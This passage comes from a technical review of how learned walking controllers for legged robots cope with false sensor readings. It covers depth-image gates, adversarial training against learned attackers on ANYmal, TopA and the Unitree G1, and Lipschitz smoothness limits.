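This kind of caution can help. A system by Fu and colleagues predicts from body readings whether the robot will fall within the next second. When the predicted probability is above 50 per cent, the system lowers the speed limit by 0.2 m/s, and otherwise it raises the limit by 0.05 m/s. In simulations with slippery patches, rough ground and a changing load, this increased the success rate from 80 to 87 per cent, while the average time rose from 106 to 118 seconds. Slowing down only works before the robot starts a movement it can't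 stop, so it wouldn't help a robot that loses its camera in the middle of a jump.

### False ground that looks real

A gate that uses only depth images can reject a bad image only if it differs from a good one. A real pit and the reflection of a ceiling in a polished floor can produce the same depth image, so the gate must either accept both or reject both. If it rejects them, the robot can't use its camera to cross real gaps, but if it accepts them, the robot may jump over solid floor or refuse to walk on it.

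Depth images from more positions may not reveal an error, even if the controller has a memory. A flat mirror makes a stationary room look as if an identical room lay behind the glass, and this false room stays in the same place as the camera moves. The robot needs another kind of evidence to detect the mirror, such as colour, the strength of the returning light or the touch of a foot.

Most of PROOF's training errors are easier to recognize than this. They include blank images, heavy noise and sharp rectangles at the nearest or farthest possible distance. The lower score on reflection-like ellipses and stripes suggests that the gate partly learned what the training errors look like. A waving mirror also differs from a shiny floor because its false image keeps moving. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-designed errors can't cover every sensor failure. They also warn that the predicted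 variance is not a calibrated measure of how wrong the terrain estimate is.

### Could an adversary attack the gate?

None of the three papers on walking controllers describes testing the gate or the switching rule against a learned adversary. Shi and colleagues' attack on ANYmal comes closest, but it falsified the robot's orientation rather than the height map. Orientation is part of proprioception, so falling back on proprioception would not protect a controller from this attack.

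An adversary able to alter PROOF's depth images could search for the image that changes the joint targets most while keeping the gate score at 0.5 or higher. With access to the weights, it could use the gradient methods described earlier and add a penalty for scores below 0.5. The rule against flickering would help the adversary, because an open gate stays open at a score of 0.55, while a closed one would reject the same image. The search might still find nothing harmful, because the gate takes the policy's estimates as input and could learn to detect unusual ones. But a 97 per cent detection rate on random errors is weak evidence that the gate would catch errors chosen to avoid detection.

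VB-Com would require a different attack because its estimators don't read the map. An adversary could show the perceptive policy a false map and rely on the delay before the first collision, or falsify the body readings to influence the switch directly. The threshold follows the average of the last five predictions, so it detects sudden drops better than slow ones. A steadily falling prediction is only about two steps' decline below its five-step average, so with α at 0.5, a decline of less than about 0.25 per step might never trigger the switch. Similarly, a slowly growing lean can escape a check that compares each reading with the last estimate.

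Forcing a gate to close is probably easier than deceiving it, since a bright light or a covered lens may be enough. A closed gate does limited damage on stairs, because the robot can still walk blind. It would do the most harm just before a jump. PROOF's training included no image bursts on gaps, and its teacher always had a map there, so the robot has never practised crossing a gap with the gate closed.

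## Does training against an adversary help?

A gate on the depth sensor can't protect a robot from a false orientation reading, so researchers have also tried to make the walking policy itself more robust. They let a learned adversary attack the policy in simulation, then train the policy further while the attacks continue. Robots with policies trained this way withstand the adversary used in training and stumble less on real ground. It is less clear how well they cope with a new adversary or a false height map.

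### Attack, retrain, attack again

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on their simulated blind ANYmal, which they commanded to walk forward at 0.4 m/s:

1. They trained an adversary that could push the body forwards, backwards and to one side. It made the robot fall.
2. They trained the policy further while this adversary attacked it.
3. They trained a new adversary that could push to either side. It made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction that had been off limits to the first one.

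In another simulation, Shi and colleagues started with a policy trained only with pushes from roughly in front or behind. An adversary found that the policy was weak against pushes to one side. Retraining fixed that weakness but not the one on the other side, which a second adversary then found. After another round of training, the robot resisted pushes to both sides. Repeating this loop can therefore make a policy steadily harder to topple, but it never shows that no weaknesses remain.

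In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) first trained a walking policy for 1,000 iterations on TopA, a blind two-legged robot 70 cm tall. They then ran five rounds of alternating training, each with 200 iterations for the adversary and 200 for the policy, keeping the other network fixed. The adversary altered the velocity commands and the gravity vector, and applied forces to the feet.

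To test the result, they pushed the simulated robot's torso steadily with up to 30 N along each axis and timed how long it stayed up, to a maximum of ten seconds. The average rose from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. Many of the pushes were too weak to topple either policy, which limited how much the average could rise, but the average time lost to falls shrank by about four-fifths, from 1.52 to 0.29 seconds. When they added strong random noise to the commands, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 12 before. It followed commands slightly less accurately when walking backwards and more accurately in every other direction.

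Some of this improvement may have come simply from longer training, because the five rounds gave the policy another 1,000 iterations. Maslennikov and colleagues don't include the amount of training in their list of settings that the policies shared. Both tests also measured tolerance of pushes and erratic commands, so they don't show how much better the robot coped with a false gravity vector.

### Why random errors aren't enough

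Domain randomization also trains a policy on errors and disturbances, and it is simpler because it needs no adversary, but it covers only what its designers thought to vary. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that it usually varies a fixed list of simulation settings. They instead apply disturbances to the joint torques that depend on the robot's state, to imitate differences between simulation and reality that such a list would miss.

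Timing is another problem. Shi and colleagues suspect that random draws from an unchanging distribution hardly ever produce a dangerous sequence, and the rod from the earlier example supports them. At any given moment, random noise had less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of making the rod swing as far as the well-timed wave did. Maslennikov and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots for 24 control steps per iteration, so 1,000 iterations amount to about 23 days of walking. A policy facing odds like the rod's could train for that long, or even for millions of years, without meeting the sequence that topples it, and so couldn't learn to resist it.

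Making the random errors larger is a poor remedy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that too much randomization degrades a policy's performance. If any reading may be badly wrong at any moment, the policy has to rely less on all of them, including the ones it needs for balance.

Training with random pushes makes a policy harder to topple, and Shi and colleagues found that further training against an adversary made it harder still, especially on uneven ground. To compare policies, they trained a new adversary against each one and lowered its force limit until the robot stayed up. These adversaries were trained with many force limits, so this comparison is better than the earlier trial at 2°, which only scaled down an attack learned at 3°.

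### ANYmal after retraining

Shi and colleagues trained the finished perceptive ANYmal policy further with the same reward. During this extra training, each simulated robot had a 5 per cent chance of facing the learned adversary, which could alter orientation readings and commands, and push the feet. The other robots faced the usual random disturbances. The researchers kept the chance low because the adversary makes robots fall so easily that a policy facing it too often can become overcautious.

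They then trained new adversaries against the improved policy, but these failed to make it fall even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The original policy had lost its balance at 3°. The attacks also failed on the real robot, even though an operator was pushing it at the same time.

The robot paid very little for this in ordinary walking:

| Terrain | Change in speed error | Change in average joint torque |
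|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.002 m/s | +0.42 Nm |
| Rough | −0.006 m/s | −1.76 Nm |
| Stairs | +0.008 m/s | +0.26 Nm |
| Random stones | +0.006 m/s | −0.26 Nm |

The new policy also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, where the old one quickly lost it. Its training didn't specifically include those surfaces, so the benefit seems to extend beyond the adversary's attacks. But these were demonstrations, and Shi and colleagues don't report how often each policy succeeded.

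The failed attacks are harder to interpret than the successful ones, because they may have failed only because the adversaries were badly trained. The zero-sum adversary, for example, failed to topple even the original ANYmal policy. Shi and colleagues also found that each training run tends to settle on one way of attacking, so a few failed runs can miss a weakness that another run would find. Even a search with 100 or more adversaries, as in *Learned Optimal Adversary*, can miss much stronger attacks.

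### An adversary that chooses its moments

Zhang, Cao and colleagues gave their adversary control over much more of the robot. They worked with a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose 29 joints and LiDAR height map give an attacker plenty to alter. In the version for walking, the adversary can:

- add errors to the body and joint readings,
- scale the height map and shift it up or down,
- change the joint targets that the policy outputs,
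- change the gains of the PD controller and the torques of the motors.

At every control step it also makes a yes-or-no decision, b, about whether to attack at all. With b equal to 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, the sensor and action errors enter like this:

policy's input = true reading + b × sensor error

joint targets = policy's output + b × action error

Every attack has a price. The adversary learns to maximize

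attack reward − λ × number of steps attacked

where λ is the cost of attacking for one step. Suppose λ is 0.1. If an attack on a robot walking steadily across a flat floor would raise the adversary's expected reward by 0.02, the attack isn't worth making. If an attack just as a foot reaches for a stair would raise it by 0.5, it is. The adversary therefore has to learn where the policy is weak as well as how to exploit the weakness. Zhang, Cao and colleagues called it a "critical attack policy", then renamed it "selective" when they published a revised version of the same work as *Keep on Going*.

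The adversary is rewarded for causing safety failures such as falls and for lowering the walking policy's expected reward. Zhang, Cao and colleagues avoided a zero-sum reward because it doesn't guarantee that the adversary keeps improving. A policy trained against a weak adversary may learn little beyond how to beat that adversary.

As with TopA, the walking policy and the adversary take turns training, and each stays fixed while the other learns. The policy starts already trained, and the adversary starts from random weights. The adversary isn't used after training, so the method adds no computation when the robot walks.

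When a simulated robot walked from flat ground towards stairs, the adversary made it fall with only a few attacks, which came as the robot prepared to climb. The adversary attacked a larger share of steps on harder terrain.

*Keep on Going* compares three ways of training, with success rates in simulation:

| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
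| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The adversary could alter the same things as the random disturbances, and by the same amounts, so the drop from 94.4 per cent to zero comes from which errors it chose and when it applied them. The second policy would have seemed nearly ready for use if it had been tested only with random errors.

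The 95.7 per cent shows that the policy learned to resist this kind of adversary. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't describe training a new adversary against the finished policy, so the figure doesn't show how well the policy would resist one. In Shi and colleagues' example with pushes, the retrained robot could resist its old adversary and still fail against the next one.

### What constant attack does to a policy

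Zhang, Cao and colleagues also trained policies against an adversary that attacked at every step. This adversary was a stronger attacker than the selective one, but training against it gave worse results. As they increased the size of the attacks through four levels, the policies trained under constant attack performed progressively worse in simulations *without* any attack. They lost more performance than policies trained with domain randomization, while those trained against the selective adversary declined more slowly.

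Their explanation is that under constant attack, the policy rarely walks normally in training, and it learns to act defensively all the time instead of correcting particular weaknesses. Short, slow steps make sense for a robot whose readings might be wrong at any moment, but they waste time on a clean, flat floor.

The penalty λ therefore needs tuning. In the separate task of copying recorded whole-body movements, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced how often the adversary attacked and improved the resulting policy. Raising it further, up to 10, made attacks so rare that the policy learned little from them and performed worse.

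Shi and colleagues dealt with the same problem by limiting the number of robots exposed to the adversary rather than how often it attacked. Neither team tested the other's solution, so we don't know which works better.

Training against selective attacks may also give the policy little practice against slow errors. Penalizing the adversary for every step it attacks favors short, sharp attacks, but many natural errors, such as a gyroscope bias or the false heights from a shiny floor, last a long time. The wave that toppled the rod was harmless at any single moment and took up to three seconds, or 150 control steps at 50 steps a second, to do its damage. The published formula also limits the size and number of the errors but not how fast they change, so an error could jump from zero to its maximum in a single step, which real orientation errors seldom do.

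### Does it help on real ground?

In the first version of their work, Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran 20 trials per terrain on the real G1. The success rate on stairs was 45 per cent with domain randomization and 85 per cent with adversarial training, or nine successes against 17. *Keep on Going* reports a larger set of 50 trials per terrain:

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
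|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65 to 90 per cent, a relative increase of 38 per cent, which is presumably the source of the 40 per cent in the paper's abstract. Half of the figures in the table are odd numbers, which 50 pass-or-fail trials can't produce, so the exact counts are unclear. Still, the gains on slopes and stairs are far too large to be due to chance.

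The policy didn't become overly conservative either. In undisturbed simulations, its average speed error was 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for the policy trained with domain randomization. As with ANYmal, the results show no sign that a modest amount of adversarial training worsens ordinary walking.

Nobody falsified the robot's sensor readings in the real trials, though. The trials show that the robot trips and slips less, which matters more to most owners than resistance to an attacker, but they don't show why. The adversary had altered motor gains and torques as well as readings, and real motors never behave exactly like simulated ones. Practice with motors that respond unexpectedly might explain much of the improvement, and Cha and colleagues provide this kind of practice without any false readings. The extra training may have helped too.

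### The height map remains untested

The results for ANYmal and the G1 don't show whether adversarial training protects a robot against a false height map. Shi and colleagues expect the map to be vulnerable, but they did not alter ANYmal's height samples in the retraining or the renewed attacks.

The G1's adversary altered the map only along with everything else. The success rates in simulation also combine walking with copying whole-body movements, a task in which the adversary couldn't alter a map. Adversarial training helped in that task too. With it, the real robot completed a 120-second dance, whereas a policy trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 65 seconds. Adversarial training can therefore produce large gains without practice against false maps.

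The adversary's changes to the map were also mild, because they scaled and shifted every height by the same amounts. Such changes can turn a 16 cm step into a 19 cm step, but they leave a flat floor flat, so they can't create a pit in a polished floor. Nor can they make a stair vanish behind the edge of a landing. The shift may not even affect the policy, which receives each height as a difference from the map's average. The shift cancels out if the adversary applies it before the software subtracts that average. If the adversary applies it afterwards, the policy receives values that no real floor could produce.

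In the real trials, though, the adversarially trained policy avoided tripping on thin ridges where two kinds of terrain met. The ridges barely showed up in the height map, and the policy trained with domain randomization often fell there. The adversarially trained policy may have learned to rely less on the map, or just to lift its feet higher.

### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

A different defence restricts the policy directly. It sets a limit, L, on how much the output can change when the input changes:

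change in joint targets ≤ L × change in readings

The smallest L that always works is called the function's Lipschitz constant. If L is 2, a false reading that changes the gravity vector by 0.05, or about 3° of lean, can move a joint target by at most 0.1 radians. On Wang and colleagues' Go2, that 0.1 radians would produce 2.5 newton-metres of unwanted torque. *Keep on Going* describes imposing such a limit either by adding a penalty during training or by building the network so that it can't exceed the limit. A penalty only discourages steep responses, so the limit isn't guaranteed unless someone checks the finished network.

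Checking this is difficult. The product that Shi and colleagues used to keep their adversary's errors smooth also gives a valid L for a walking policy, but that L can be far too high. Suppose one layer copies a reading into two neurons and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The output never changes, yet the product of the layers' sums is 1 × 2 = 2. Forcing this product down may therefore restrict the policy much more than necessary. Maslennikov and colleagues penalize only the last layer's weights, to prevent extreme joint targets. This restricts the policy less, but the other factors in the product can still grow.

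Any such limit also applies to true readings, so a policy that barely reacts to a false lean of 3° will barely react to a real one. The rod shows how harmful this can be. Its controller pushes back with a strength of 40 for each unit of measured lean, while gravity tips it with a strength of 19.6. If we reduce the controller's strength from 40 to 25, a constant sensor error of 3° makes the rod settle at a lean of 13.9° instead of 5.9°, because the controller's strength now exceeds gravity's by much less. The worst sine wave makes the rod swing by about 18° instead of 14°. If we reduce the strength below 19.6, the rod falls over even without sensor error.

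A gentler response is therefore not always safer, because a robot that would fall without active control needs a certain minimum response to stay up, and needs it quickly when a foot slips or catches on a step. Smoothing can still help when a neural network's output changes steeply in directions unrelated to balance, since gradient attacks exploit those directions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues credit earlier research with using such limits to smooth a humanoid's movements and help its policy transfer from simulation to the real robot. But the designer has to remove the useless sensitivity and keep the rest, and a single L for the whole network limits both.

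Smoothness also doesn't protect against errors with harmful timing. The rod's controller is perfectly smooth, because its push is proportional to the reading, but the slow wave still toppled the rod. Smoothness offers little protection against large errors either. With L at 2, a height that is wrong by a metre could move a joint target by 2 radians, more than enough to make a robot fall. Handling errors that large requires a way to reject the map, such as the gates described earlier.

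### The price of a guarantee

Unlike adversarial training, a smoothness limit supports a claim about every error within the budget, including those that no adversary has found. In principle, we could combine the limit with the bound on lost reward that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020.

That bound is useful only if a false reading shifts the action by less than about 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation of the random noise that the policy adds to it. If that standard deviation is 0.2 radians, the shift has to stay below 0.005 radians, which for a gravity error of 0.05 requires an L of no more than 0.1. When the robot really leans by 10°, the gravity vector changes by about 0.17, which could then move a joint target by only about 1°. Other readings, such as the speed of rotation, would allow a somewhat larger response, but it would still be far too weak to prevent a fall.

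A proof that also covered the robot's motion from one footfall to the next could allow a strong response to a lean and still show that the robot recovers from the resulting errors. But that calculation is much harder because every footfall abruptly changes the equations of motion.
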